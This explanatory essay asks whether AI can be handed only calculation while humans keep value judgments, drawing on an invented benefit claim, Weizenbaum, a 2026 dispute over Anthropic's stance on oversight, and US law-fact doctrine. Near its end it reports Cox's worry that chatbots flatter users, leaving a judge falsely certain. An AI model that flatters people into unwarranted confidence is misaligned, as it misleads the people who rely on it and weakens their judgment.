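# Whether AI can be given only the calculation, without the value judgments

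## What it means to hand over only the calculation

When an organisation hands work to artificial intelligence (AI), people often say that the machine does the technical part and humans keep the value judgments. This is a claim about delegation, which means giving another person, body or AI system a task and some authority over how to do it. The claim is that an organisation can delegate the arithmetic in a task and keep everything that requires a view about what is right or what matters more. The idea is much older than AI. Lawyers have long tried to separate questions of fact from questions of law, and governments have long let clerks do the sums that determine what a person receives.

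### One benefit claim, three tasks

In an invented case, a woman out of work claims a benefit of £400 a fortnight. She may earn £150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and the office reduces her payment by half of any income above that. She must also make "reasonable efforts" to find a job. In one fortnight she works three shifts, for £92, £115 and £78. Her bank statement also shows £60 from a neighbour who bought her old bicycle and £40 from her brother, whom she drives to work. She applies for six jobs and turns down a night shift because she has a small child at home. How much should the office pay her?

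The wages add up to £285, which is £135 over the free amount. Half of that is £67.50, so she gets £332.50. This is a calculation, an operation whose result follows once somebody has fixed the inputs and method. Clerks can do it without an opinion about unemployment, and if two of them reach different totals, at least one is wrong.

If the other two receipts both count as "income", her income is £385 and her payment falls to £282.50. The arithmetic is the same as before, but £50 depends on whether those receipts count. The office has to find out whether the brother was chipping in for petrol, paying her to be his driver, or giving her a present. That is a question of fact, which is about what happened or what is the case. The office also has to know whether "income" covers a one-off sale of a person's own belongings. More detail about the bicycle won't help with that, because it is a question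 of law, which is about what a legal rule means or requires.

An official must also decide whether the mother made "reasonable efforts" to find work, even if everyone agrees that she applied for six jobs, turned one down and has a small child. Lawyers call whether established facts meet a legal standard a mixed question, and courts have tests for who makes the final decision on such questions. It is also a normative judgment, which is a decision about what ought to be done, what matters more, or whether a standard such as "reasonable" is met. The official is weighing the child's need for her at night against the public's interest in getting her back to work. If the official decides that her efforts were not reasonable, she may get nothing.

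Giving the facts to the machine and the law to humans does not separate calculation from judgment. An official has no formula for deciding whether to believe the brother, and how sure the official should be before cutting a payment depends on which mistake is worse. Some questions of law, such as whether wages are income, have only one sensible answer. So "the software only deals with facts" and "the software only calculates" are different assurances, and an office could honestly give one while the other was false.

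### A weak claim and a strong claim

"Only the calculation" can mean two things, and the argument for one often gets used to support the other.

The weak claim is that once somebody has fixed every input and the method, what remains contains no value choice. Write the payment as

*payment = 400 − r × (income − f)*, for income above *f*.

Here *r* (one half) and *f* (£150) are parameters, meaning numbers or settings that somebody must choose before a calculation can run. Once *r*, *f*, the £400, the income and the formula are fixed, the payment is fixed too, almost by definition, and nothing is left to choose. This also holds for a program that makes random draws, as chatbots commonly do when they produce text, because the draw is another input that can be fixed.

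The weak claim covers too much. A trained AI model with fixed settings and a fixed input is also a formula, though an enormous one. If someone gives it the claimant's file and asks whether her efforts were reasonable, it will produce an answer entirely by arithmetic, which makes the answer a calculation by the definition above. But the question is normative, and the people who chose the training data and wrote the instructions shaped the answer, even if they never thought about mothers and night shifts. Since "the machine only calculates" is true both of adding the wages and of judging the efforts, it cannot be a reason for handing over one and keeping the other.

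The strong claim, which is the one people want to hear, is that an office can hand over real tasks while every value choice stays with a human. This does not follow from the weak claim, which applies only once somebody has fixed all of those choices before the machine starts. Suppose the instruction is "add up her income" and nobody has ruled on whether the £60 from the bicycle counts. The sum cannot be completed until that is settled, so it will be settled by a default in the software, the label the bank attached to the transfer, or a language model's guess. The calculation after that is flawless, and the weak claim holds. But the strong claim has already failed, because no official decided whether the £60 should count as income.

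A defender of the strong claim can reasonably reply that the office could settle more in advance. A written rule that private sales don't count, for example, would close the gap. This approach works for many gaps, and it may work completely for the wage sum. But somebody has to foresee the cases, and there is no obvious end to the circumstances that could bear on "reasonable efforts", which is one reason lawmakers use such a vague term. An office that wrote out the right answer for every possible file would already have done the work it meant to give the AI.

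When people offer the assurance that value judgments stay with a human, they mean the person or body that has the authority to make them and has to answer for them. A programmer who decides to treat every bank credit as income is making a value judgment, but the programmer being human is not enough to meet that assurance.

### Where a value choice can hide

One place a value judgment can enter is the wording of the question. "Were her efforts reasonable?" is hard to compute, so a designer will be tempted to ask something countable instead, such as whether the claimant sent at least five applications in the fortnight. The woman with six applications passes, and so does a man who sends the same hopeless letter to five employers. A carpenter who spent the two weeks on one serious application, including a trial day in the workshop, fails. Counting the applications is a calculation, but the designer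 made a normative judgment earlier by replacing one question with another, and a reader can't see that judgment in the results.

The parameters also involve value judgments. Some are openly political. If *r* rises from a half to three quarters, the state saves money and the claimant gains less from an extra shift. The length of the assessment period also affects how much people receive, though it looks more like bookkeeping. If someone earns £600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, the office pays £175 and then £400, or £575 in all. If the office assessed four weeks at a time, with the benefit and the free amount both doubled, it would pay £650, even though the work and *r* were the same. People with steady hours would see no difference. A cut-off on a risk score is another parameter that can look technical but involves a value judgment.

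Even when the question is well worded and the parameters are disclosed, deciding how to use the answer can involve a value choice. The same income figure of £385 could bring the woman a letter asking about two odd receipts, an automatic deduction, or a fraud investigation. The law often gives the official discretion to choose among several permitted outcomes, and software that goes straight from the figure to the deduction makes that choice for the official.

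Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, emphasize this last step. They use "AI delegation" in a narrower sense than usual, for cases where a person adopts an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or less thought than before. Asking a chatbot for background need not be delegation in this sense, but acting on its answer may be. They also warn that people who treat a model's output as neutral information, when it is advice with values built in, may adopt those values without knowing it.

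Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's point about supervision matters most for the strong claim, because the usual defense of that claim is that "a human makes the final decision". A caseworker might open a file and see "income £385, reduce payment" above a button marked "confirm", with forty more files to get through before lunch. Formally, the caseworker decides. But the machine may have supplied the framing, the alternatives and the default, and then, as they observe, the human is a rubber stamp. The caseworker's control depends on having the time, information and incentive to disagree. It is much less clear how often this goes wrong. Most of the studies the paper cites on people's use of chatbots for advice measured intentions, willingness or self-reported use, rather than observing decisions. Older research on automation found that people sometimes relied too heavily on machine advice and sometimes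 rejected it after seeing it err, so rubber-stamping is a risk of this arrangement but can't be assumed in every case.

### Weizenbaum's contrast, and a reply

The contrast between judgment and calculation entered the debate about computers largely through Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 he created ELIZA, an early chatbot, and was troubled that users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) lists the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, from whom Weizenbaum took the theme of calculation, among the book's influences. Weizenbaum also discussed the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote in 1892 that a scientist should strive to eliminate himself from his judgments. Weizenbaum thought most scientists he knew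 would still agree, and that this ideal asked people to turn themselves into instruments.

Weizenbaum argued that "judgment" was the wrong word for a computer's decision, which was "a determined calculation, a logical process which could have only one outcome". Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his book, presents this as a distinction between deciding, which can be programmed, and choosing, which is the product of judgment. In passages that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum conceded that computers *can* make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that in some cases they may even get them right. He objected that they would do so on grounds no human being should be willing to accept. He therefore saw the limits on using computers as a matter of what people ought to do rather than what computers can do, and his own rule was that "we ought not now to give computers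 tasks that demand wisdom".

A good accuracy record would not have persuaded Weizenbaum to let a machine rule on "reasonable efforts" in the benefit claim, since he had already granted that it might be right. His argument also implies that deciding which tasks to hand over is itself a normative judgment, which no calculation can make. But he did not supply a test for which tasks demand wisdom. Adding wages surely doesn't, judging efforts seems to, and the bicycle money falls somewhere in between, as much official work seems to. He also wavers on whether his rule is permanent. The "now" in it suggests that it might lapse if somebody found a way to make computers wise, but elsewhere in the same passage he says the machine's grounds are "always and necessarily" unacceptable.

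A philosophical reply from 2024 argues that if judgment and calculation are so different in kind, one cannot replace the other. Calculation has no purpose of its own, so people have to give it one by judging what to measure, which data to use and what the result is for. This also holds for neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. People label the examples or decide which outputs to reward. Even when a program sorts unlabelled data into groups, somebody has usually cleaned the data, set the number of groups and worked out what the groups mean. These judgments become premises that the calculation cannot question. The reply therefore calls for openness about the judgments, more than about how the programs work.

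The reply seems right as far as it goes. Weizenbaum's rule directs attention to the hard task, judging "reasonable efforts", but the reply implies that one should examine the wage sum too, because somebody once decided that wages should reduce the benefit and that childcare costs should not offset them. However, this gives the strong claim only limited support. Some human judgment is always involved, but it may be the judgment of a designer who left years ago, about cases nothing like this one.

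### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies have recently been arguing over the same line on a much larger scale. On November 25, 2026, Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported in the news outlet Axios that, according to her sources, many people at Anthropic believed humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. She cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". She also reported his view that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, and a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured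 surrendering human free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

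Amodei's distinction is a boundary rule, meaning that it separates the tasks people may delegate or automate from those they may not. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei's examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software end to end, and that he called his view of these "mixed". Amodei also accepted that some uses may need limits, such as AI that builds the next AI systems too autonomously.

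The mixed view is easy to understand, because all three of his examples involve value choices. Whoever designs a cancer drug has to decide how much nausea is acceptable in exchange for extra months of life. A car that leaves cyclists more room makes its passengers later. And suppose a benefits office asks an AI system to write all its payment software, with only the instruction to pay people what the rules allow. Nobody has asked the system to govern, but its code will still determine whether petrol money from a claimant's brother counts as income, and no official will have made that decision unless one thinks to look for it.

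## How US courts divide questions of fact, questions of law and mixed questions

In the United States, whether a question counts as one of fact, one of law or a mixture of the two determines who answers it and how easily a higher court can change the answer. In a jury trial, the jury finds the facts and the judge states the law. The label also affects the standard of review, which is how far a higher court defers to the body whose decision it is checking. Appeals judges decide questions of law *de novo*, meaning without deferring to the earlier answer. They overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error, which requires a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge got it wrong. Findings of fact therefore usually survive an appeal, even when the appeals judges would have decided differently.

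Mixed questions, such as whether the mother in the benefit claim made "reasonable efforts", are harder to place. Judge Jon Newman, in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (2026), writes that federal courts usually use the term for a further step, applying the law to the facts. He warns that the name is misleading because law and fact remain distinct in a mixed question.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, thought in 1881 that a judge could decide in advance what counts as careless and leave the jury only the facts. The judge would give jurors an instruction for each version of events they might find. For example, the driver was careless if he saw the child, but not if a parked van hid her. Once the jurors had settled what happened, the verdict would follow almost mechanically. In 1924 Francis Bohlen, a scholar of accident law, replied that nobody can anticipate every combination of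 circumstances, so a court can at best announce broad principles and let the jury work out what they require in the case before it. American practice mostly follows Bohlen. Judges tell jurors to ask whether the driver took reasonable care, and the jurors decide both what he did and whether it was careful enough.

### Three cases from the 1980s

For decades, the Supreme Court had no settled rule for reviewing mixed questions. In 1943 it admitted that in tax cases the effect of any general rule would "depend largely upon the attitude with which the case is approached".

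In *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), Black workers at a railway-car factory in Alabama challenged a seniority system that they said discriminated against them. Federal law protected seniority systems unless the differences in treatment came from an intention to discriminate. The trial judge found no such intention. The appeals court disagreed and made its own finding, reasoning that intent was an "ultimate" fact that it could judge for itself. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that intent is a question of fact, even when the outcome of the case depends on it, and that the appeals court owed the trial judge deference. In a footnote, the Court defined mixed questions and, as Newman recounts, conceded that it had sometimes reviewed them afresh and sometimes for clear error. It did not decide which standard should apply.

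Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, proposed a way to choose. The issue in *United States v. McConney* (1984) was whether urgent circumstances excused federal officers from the usual requirements before they entered and searched a home. Judge William Norris wrote that the choice should depend on the kind of thinking a question requires. Appeals courts should defer on questions that draw on a fact-finder's experience of how people behave, and decide afresh those that require a court to exercise judgment about "the values that animate legal principles". Norris thought the case for fresh review was especially strong where constitutional rights were involved.

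Of all the tests, this one comes closest to the line people want to draw for AI, because it sends a question to a different decision-maker when answering it involves values. But it has never caught every such question. Deciding whether a driver took reasonable care also involves values, such as how much delay a pedestrian's safety is worth, and courts leave that decision to juries and rarely overturn it.

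*Miller v. Fenton* (1985) concerned a murder confession in New Jersey. A detective told the suspect, Frank Miller, that he was not a criminal and needed help, and falsely said that the victim was still alive. Miller confessed within an hour and then collapsed. State judges found the confession voluntary, and a statute told federal courts to presume that state courts' factual findings were correct. The Supreme Court held that voluntariness was a legal question, which federal judges had to decide for themselves, even though it sounds like a question about the suspect's state of mind. The Court added that the choice of label is "sometimes as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis", and had often depended on which court was better placed to decide.

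Within three years, the Court treated whether a company intended to discriminate as a question of fact, in *Pullman-Standard*, and whether a suspect confessed freely as a question of law, in *Miller*. In the same year as *Miller*, it also treated whether a juror was biased as a question of fact, because the trial judge had watched the juror answer and an appeals court had only the transcript. The Court's views about who should have the last word explain these labels much better than the subject matter of the questions does.

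### Taking the "insider" question apart

Courts today use the test from the Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018). The company Lakeridge went bankrupt owing more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its owner, MBP Equity Partners. It proposed a reorganisation that would leave both creditors worse off, and the bank refused. A bankruptcy judge can impose such a plan on an unwilling creditor only if another creditor who would be worse off has agreed, and an "insider's" agreement does not count. MBP was plainly an insider because it owned Lakeridge.

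Kathleen Bartlett, an MBP board member and Lakeridge officer, then offered MBP's claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon with whom she was romantically involved. He bought it, at less than a fifth of a cent on the dollar, and agreed to the plan. If Rabkin was an insider too, his agreement did not count and Lakeridge faced liquidation.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, split the question into parts. The legal part is what makes someone an insider. The statute says only that the term "includes" directors, officers and people in control, so courts have added others. The Ninth Circuit's test required that the person be about as close to the debtor as the people the statute lists, and that the deal be at less than arm's length. Appeals courts choose such a test without deferring to the bankruptcy judge.

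The factual part is who did what, when, how and why. The bankruptcy judge found that Rabkin and Bartlett lived apart and managed their money separately, and that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment. An appeals court may set aside those findings only for clear error. Even plain facts can be hard to establish, though. Bartlett answered "I guess", and then "Well, no—yes", when a lawyer asked her whether the relationship was romantic.

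Those parts are easy to separate. The remaining question is whether these facts make Rabkin an insider under that test, and Kagan narrowed it step by step. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, he was not an insider if he bought the claim at arm's length, meaning as though he and the seller were strangers. So the question becomes whether Rabkin and MBP dealt with each other like strangers.

At this point the question, as the Court put it in a later case, "can be reduced no further". More facts would not settle it, because the judge already had them, and courts had no more detailed rule to apply. Kagan's opinion observed that they simply state the arm's-length requirement and then look hard at the case. The bankruptcy judge had to weigh the separate homes, the romance and the $5,000 together and decide whether the requirement was met.

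The Court called this "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets" and told appeals courts to review the answer only for clear error, since the bankruptcy judge had heard the witnesses. Under its general rule, which lawyers call the predominance test, the standard of review depends on whether answering a mixed question "entails primarily legal or factual work". Appeals courts should usually decide afresh when the work consists of developing principles that will help decide other cases, and usually defer when it consists of weighing evidence and judging credibility in one case. The Court cited a 1960 ruling that had likewise treated whether a transfer was a "gift" for tax purposes as an inference from the basic facts. By that reasoning, whoever heard the explanation of the £40 in the benefit claim firsthand would decide whether it was a present from the claimant's brother.

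The mixed question looked factual only because of the test that came before it, a point four of the nine justices made. The Court had taken the Ninth Circuit's test as given, declining to consider whether it was right. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by three colleagues, pointed out that a director remains an insider however fair a particular deal was. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, though, someone who closely resembles a person on the list, such as a romantic partner who behaves in most respects like a spouse, is not an insider if a single deal was at arm's length. She suggested that a court could instead compare the person with those on the list and ignore the deal, or weigh the relationship and the deal together. Either approach might involve more legal work, which would change the standard of review. Rabkin might have lost under both, because Bartlett had offered the claim to nobody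 else and there was no evidence that anyone had negotiated the price.

The value choice in *Lakeridge* was whether bankruptcy law should treat the vote of an officer's lover as suspect, as it does the vote of an officer's relative. The Ninth Circuit made that choice when it wrote its test. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the remaining question was whether two people had behaved like strangers, and the Court could call that question factual without considering the value choice.

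### From Lakeridge to Urias-Orellana

Statutes also use the term "question of law", and in *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020) the Supreme Court had to decide what the term covered in one of them. Two men whom the government had removed from the country after drug convictions asked to reopen their cases long after the deadline, arguing that they deserved extra time because they had pursued their rights diligently. The immigration authorities disagreed. Because of the men's convictions, a statute allowed courts to review only "constitutional claims or questions of law". The Court held that applying a legal standard, here diligence, to undisputed facts was a question of law under that statute. On the opposite reading, courts could not have corrected officials who stated the right standard but misapplied it badly.

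*Google v. Oracle* (2021) applied the predominance test to fair use, which is copying that copyright law allows without permission, and treated it as mainly a legal question. Google had copied parts of the Java programming platform for its Android phone system, and a jury found that this was fair use. The appeals court overturned the verdict. According to Knobbe Martens, a law firm, that court held that jurors could settle the historical facts, but that the judge should draw the inferences from those facts and reach the final conclusion. The Supreme Court agreed that judges should decide the final question afresh and ruled that nobody has a right to have a jury resolve it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary (2021), the reason was that deciding fair use "primarily involves legal work". The justices then held that Google's copying was fair, as the jury had found.

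"Fair" and "like strangers" are both vague, and a judge has to weigh many circumstances to apply either one. The Court distinguished them because a ruling on fair use helps to settle what other programmers may copy, while a ruling on Rabkin gives the next bankrupt company very little guidance.

In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), a man from Trinidad argued that his removal would cause his American son exceptional hardship, but an immigration judge found that the hardship fell short of the legal standard. The Supreme Court again held that applying the standard was a question of law, so an appeals court could hear the case. It added that a mixed question is still a question of law when answering it requires close study of the facts, although review should then be more deferential. Newman finds this hard to reconcile with the predominance test, and argues that the following year the Court unequivocally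 rejected *Wilkinson*'s language.

That later case was the Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025). When a veteran claims disability benefits and the evidence is in "approximate balance", the law gives the veteran the benefit of the doubt (National Law Review, 2025). Joshua Bufkin had served a few months in the Air Force and said his service had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two said he did not have it, and a fourth thought he did but accepted that others might disagree. The veterans' appeals board found one of the two doctors who said he did not have it "especially persuasive", noted that the doctor who made the diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records, and gave no weight to letters from his wife and mother. It concluded that the evidence was not in balance.

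Before a machine could compute whether four medical opinions are in "approximate balance", somebody would have to decide how much weight each deserves. Somebody would also have to decide how close is close enough, because the word "approximate" does not specify it. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that assigning the weights was fact-finding, that comparing them was at most a mixed question, and that the factual work predominated. Courts must therefore accept the board's answer unless it is clearly wrong. Bufkin's lawyers had compared the question with probable cause, the level of suspicion that police need for a search, because appeals courts review probable cause afresh. The Court replied that probable cause is a constitutional standard that requires substantial legal work, whereas Congress had created the veterans' rule by statute.

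Congress decided that doubtful cases should be resolved in the veteran's favor, a policy that dates to the years after the Civil War. But the board decides how doubtful a case must be for the policy to apply, and after this ruling it does so with little supervision from the courts. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She thought Congress had amended the law in 2002 to make the courts review these decisions more closely.

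A year later, Jackson wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in the asylum case *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, decided on March 4, 2026. Douglas Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman in El Salvador had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The family moved several times. Men threatened him and demanded money after each move, and one assaulted him when he visited his hometown. The immigration judge believed his testimony but refused asylum because, in the judge's view, these events did not amount to "persecution". Under the local appeals court's precedent, death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm, and Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evaluation showing that the threats had caused him any.

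Since nobody disputed the facts, the only issue on review was the judgment that they were not severe enough to count as persecution. Regional appeals courts had split on how much to defer to the agency's judgment. Five deferred on everything, while six said they reviewed the legal side afresh, though not all of them did so consistently. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts must defer on all of it and may reverse only if any reasonable decision-maker would have had to reach the opposite conclusion. The Court relied mainly on a statute that makes administrative "findings of fact" conclusive, a 1992 precedent that had read similar words to cover the whole persecution decision, and later amendments by which Congress mostly narrowed judicial review. It noted only in passing that decisions about refugee status primarily require factual findings.

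Once again, the Court did not examine a test that contained a value choice. Local precedent set how much terror a person must suffer before a threat counts as persecution, and the family had not challenged that test. The government accepted that courts would review such a test afresh if someone challenged it. The Court also did not need to decide how *Loper Bright*, its 2024 ruling that ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, would otherwise affect such cases, because a statute specifically required deference here.

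The Supreme Court saw no conflict with *Wilkinson* or *Guerrero-Lasprilla*. It said those cases were about whether a court may hear a dispute, and that calling something a question of law for that purpose does not determine how closely the court should then check the answer. Newman's view that the justices had rejected *Wilkinson*'s language therefore looks too strong. In immigration law, a court can treat a mixed question as a "question of law" when deciding whether it may hear the case, and then defer to the answer as it would to a finding of fact when deciding who wins.

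### What sort of line is this?

One explanation for these shifts is that the line is real but hard for courts to apply. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott defended a position of this kind in *Questions of Law* (1998). He argued that whether a rule covers agreed facts is a question of law when the law requires one particular answer, but not when it would permit either answer. This fits easy cases well, such as whether wages count as income. It helps less in harder cases, because judges also disagree about whether the law permits more than one answer. In *Lakeridge*, two of the three appeals judges let the finding about Rabkin stand, while the third thought it should be overturned even under deferential review.

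Proctor, in *Law and Fact in Administration* (2026), also thinks that lawyers can find a line between law and fact, and she bases it on the division of powers in the US Constitution. On the approach she calls formalist, law ends where a decision-maker can no longer claim to be describing a rule that some lawmaker made. Suppose a statute uses the word "adjacent", and the most anybody can extract from that word is "near". The statute then doesn't settle whether a point five miles from a forty-mile railway is adjacent to it, so somebody has to exercise what she calls normative judgment. On the formalist approach, that judgment belongs to the fact-finder, whether a jury or an agency. If it counted as law, the people applying statutes would also be making law, which is Congress's job.

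The approach Proctor calls functionalist developed alongside the modern administrative state in the twentieth century. It treats some of these judgments as law and assigns them on practical grounds, such as who is more competent to make them. She believes the formalist approach is legally correct, but her main complaint is that the Supreme Court has become strict about who may make and interpret law while keeping a loose idea of what law is. She thinks this combination is incoherent.

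Proctor also separates applying a standard from the political choice that may follow, when an agency picks one of several actions that would all be "in the public interest". That choice is discretion, and German limits on automated official decisions also depend on whether any discretion is left. So on her account, a "question of fact" can include deciding what is near enough or reasonable enough. An office that promised to let AI handle "only the facts" in this sense would be letting it make many normative judgments.

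Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo took a more radical view in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2003), arguing that law and fact do not differ in kind. What a statute says is a fact about the world, and a person can investigate it like any other fact. Proctor accepts that much, and treats the labels as conventions about who decides a question and by what method. She gives an example from tax guidance. Donna Lee sells cars for Bob Blue, works set hours in his showroom, needs his manager's approval for her appraisals and earns commission, so "Donna is an employee of Bob Blue". That sentence states the law if Donna is hypothetical, but it is the conclusion in her case if she is real and in court. Still, people answer questions of law by reading statutes and precedents, and questions of fact by listening to witnesses. A legal system has reason to treat that difference as important even if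 philosophers can show that law and fact do not differ in kind.

The cases best fit the view that the label gives the decision to whoever is better placed to make it. *Miller* came close to saying this, and *Lakeridge* asked which kind of court was "better suited" to the question. This view also explains how one question can carry two labels in immigration law. But a trial judge is better placed to assess a witness, an appeals court to keep the law uniform across a region, and a jury perhaps to say what ordinary people regard as careful. Deciding which of these matters most is a value judgment, and the predominance test does not avoid it by asking how much factual work a question involves.

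Newman criticizes this test. He argues that when a trial judge decides how a broad legal standard applies to the facts, the decision gives that standard a more precise meaning, and "that sounds like a legal task", no matter how many factual disputes the judge had to resolve first. He suspects that the choice between fact and law often depends on how much courts want a clear rule. Police need to know in advance what counts as probable cause, so appeals courts decide it afresh and build up guidance case by case. Nobody expects a precise rule for carelessness, so courts leave it to juries. He offers this as a hypothesis based on initial research and says it needs more study.

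Newman would therefore call the last step legal, and Proctor's formalist would call it factual. Proctor says another scholar's approach would make it a question of policy. These views differ on who should decide the last step, but none of the labels makes it mechanical.

### AI judges

The reasons courts give for deferring on facts weaken the intuitive case for having AI decide the facts while human judges decide the law. In *Lakeridge*, the bankruptcy judge received deference because that judge had heard the witnesses. An AI system that only reads the transcript lacks that advantage, just as an appeals court does. A system that questioned the witnesses itself would at least be present, and the dispute would then be about whether it could assess their testimony well enough.

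One argument in recent legal scholarship is that AI could not do a judge's work because it falls short even at finding facts. On this view, judging takes social skill to find the facts, legal skill to assess them, and an ability to justify the result. Fact-finding requires a judge to follow up on unexpected answers, notice when a story conflicts with how the world works, and decide whom to believe. Proponents of this view argue that language models predict plausible text without understanding it, and tend to apply an average of past cases where a judge has to treat each case as its own. They add that models can classify a witness's expression or tone of voice but cannot grasp what those signs mean, because they have never felt fear or shame. On this view, more computing power would not help, because AI differs from human judges in kind.

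This argument is weaker than it first appears. Much of the case against machine understanding comes from critics of early versions of ChatGPT, and even if they were right about understanding, that would not show that a system finds facts less accurately than a person. The argument also includes the concession that human judges are unreliable at reading emotions too, and that there is no independent record of what a witness felt against which to score either judges or machines. It is therefore equally hard to show that a machine reads emotions well or that it reads them worse than a judge. The abilities on the list are still useful, because people could test several of them, such as spotting a contradiction in testimony or asking the right follow-up question.

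In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) asks what happens when judges know the facts but not what they ought to do. She calls this normative uncertainty. For example, a self-driving car might predict almost perfectly whom it would hit if it swerved and whom it would hit if it didn't. Its owner could know all this and still be unsure whether it should swerve.

Cox uses the idea against both sides of the debate over AI judges. Opponents often say that people are entitled to an explanation that matches how the decision was actually made, and that opaque machines cannot give one. She replies that conscientious human judges often don't give one either. A judge torn between two legal theories may sensibly choose the result that is tolerable under both, then write an opinion that relies on one of them. Supporters say that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever makes it. But this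 assumes that somebody knows what "better" means, which engineers who build a machine around a fixed objective usually have to decide beforehand.

Cox gives two reasons not to program a machine with only the most plausible standard. The benefit claim can illustrate both. First, the machine would ignore the stakes. Suppose an official thinks it 55 per cent likely that the mother should have taken the night shift. A machine built on that view would cut off her money every time, even if wrongly paying her would cost the public £332.50 and wrongly refusing her would leave a child hungry. Second, suppose that two ways of handling her case are equally good on the favoured view, but one is much better on the other view. The official should choose that one, but a machine programmed with only the favoured view might choose the alternative, which is better on neither view and worse on one. Philosophers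 call this a violation of dominance.

Cox cautiously concludes that machines can help with normative judgment, as long as they do it in conversation with people. Her model comes from computer scientists who design "assistance games", in which a machine has to serve a person's objective but starts with incomplete information about it. Good strategies in such games include acting cautiously and asking questions. But Cox points out that these computer scientists usually infer people's objectives from their choices, even though what people choose often differs from what they aim at, and may also differ from what they ought to aim at.

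Cox thinks a language model could serve a judge as a reasonably intelligent partner in argument. It could point out flaws in the judge's reasoning, warn that two principles will conflict in some later case, or lay out the judge's views more completely than a person could keep in mind, which might change which cases look hard. Some judges have begun to use these tools, though mostly for narrower purposes. In a 2025 case about a dog left in a hot car, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's appeals court used ChatGPT to test his sense of what is common knowledge. A colleague, Judge John Howard, approved, writing that "this was no delegation of decision-making" and that the tool had helped a judge to think.

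That description is accurate only if the judge keeps doing the thinking. Cox warns that judges who rely on such tools may lose the skills they need for unusual cases, and that the conversations may take more time than they save. She also worries about chatbots that flatter their users. A judge who is rightly unsure whether a threat amounts to persecution could feel certain after talking to one, without having learned anything new about the case.

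## Calculations the law lets clerks, court-appointed masters and a private body perform

Some lawsuits leave nothing for a judge to weigh. For example, a bank sues a customer over an unpaid loan, the customer never responds, and all that remains is to work out how much the customer owes. In the US federal courts, a clerk may do that and enter a judgment the bank can enforce, without a judge seeing the file. This is about the clearest example in American law of delegating only a calculation.

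### What a clerk may add up

The clerk's power comes from Rule 55 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The clerk first records a default, which means the defendant failed to respond in time. Rule 55(b)(1) then applies if the plaintiff is asking for "a sum certain" or an amount that can be computed exactly. If the plaintiff files a sworn statement of the amount due, the clerk must enter judgment for that amount plus costs. The clerk may not do this if the defendant has appeared in the case, is a child or is legally incompetent. All other default judgments go to a judge under Rule 55(b)(2).

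Suppose a borrower owes $20,000 under a contract that sets simple interest at 6 per cent a year, and 400 days have passed. The interest is 20,000 × 0.06 × 400/365, or $1,315.07, so the clerk enters judgment for $21,315.07. The clerk does not have to decide whether 6 per cent was a fair rate. *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts* (Lee and Cantone, 2024), a study for the federal courts' rule-makers, cites a ruling that the principal and interest on a loan are generally sums certain.

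Even this sum depends on the length of the year, which is easy to overlook. Some commercial loans count a year as 360 days, which would raise the interest to $1,333.33. If the contract specifies which year to use, the clerk can follow it. Otherwise the clerk would have to choose, and the claim begins to look less certain. Where state law leaves interest for the period before judgment to a judge's discretion, the clerk can't award it.

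Suppose the contract also makes the borrower pay the bank's "reasonable" attorney's fees. The bank's lawyer claims 30 hours at $400, which is $12,000. This is easier to calculate than the interest, but somebody has to decide whether 30 hours was reasonable for a case nobody contested. Federal courts have generally held that claims for reasonable fees, claims for punitive damages and most personal injury claims are not for a sum certain.

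The federal trial court in central California has turned even this into arithmetic. Its Local Rule 55-3 sets lawyers' fees in default cases by a schedule. For a judgment between $10,000 and $50,000, the fee is $1,200 plus 6 per cent of the amount above $10,000, so the bank's lawyer would get $1,878.90. The schedule replaces a judgment with a calculation, much as the designer in the benefit claim counted job applications instead of judging the mother's efforts. But here the judges, who have the authority to decide what is reasonable, wrote and published the substitute themselves. A lawyer who thinks the schedule gives too little can still ask a judge to set the fee.

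### The jewellery commissions

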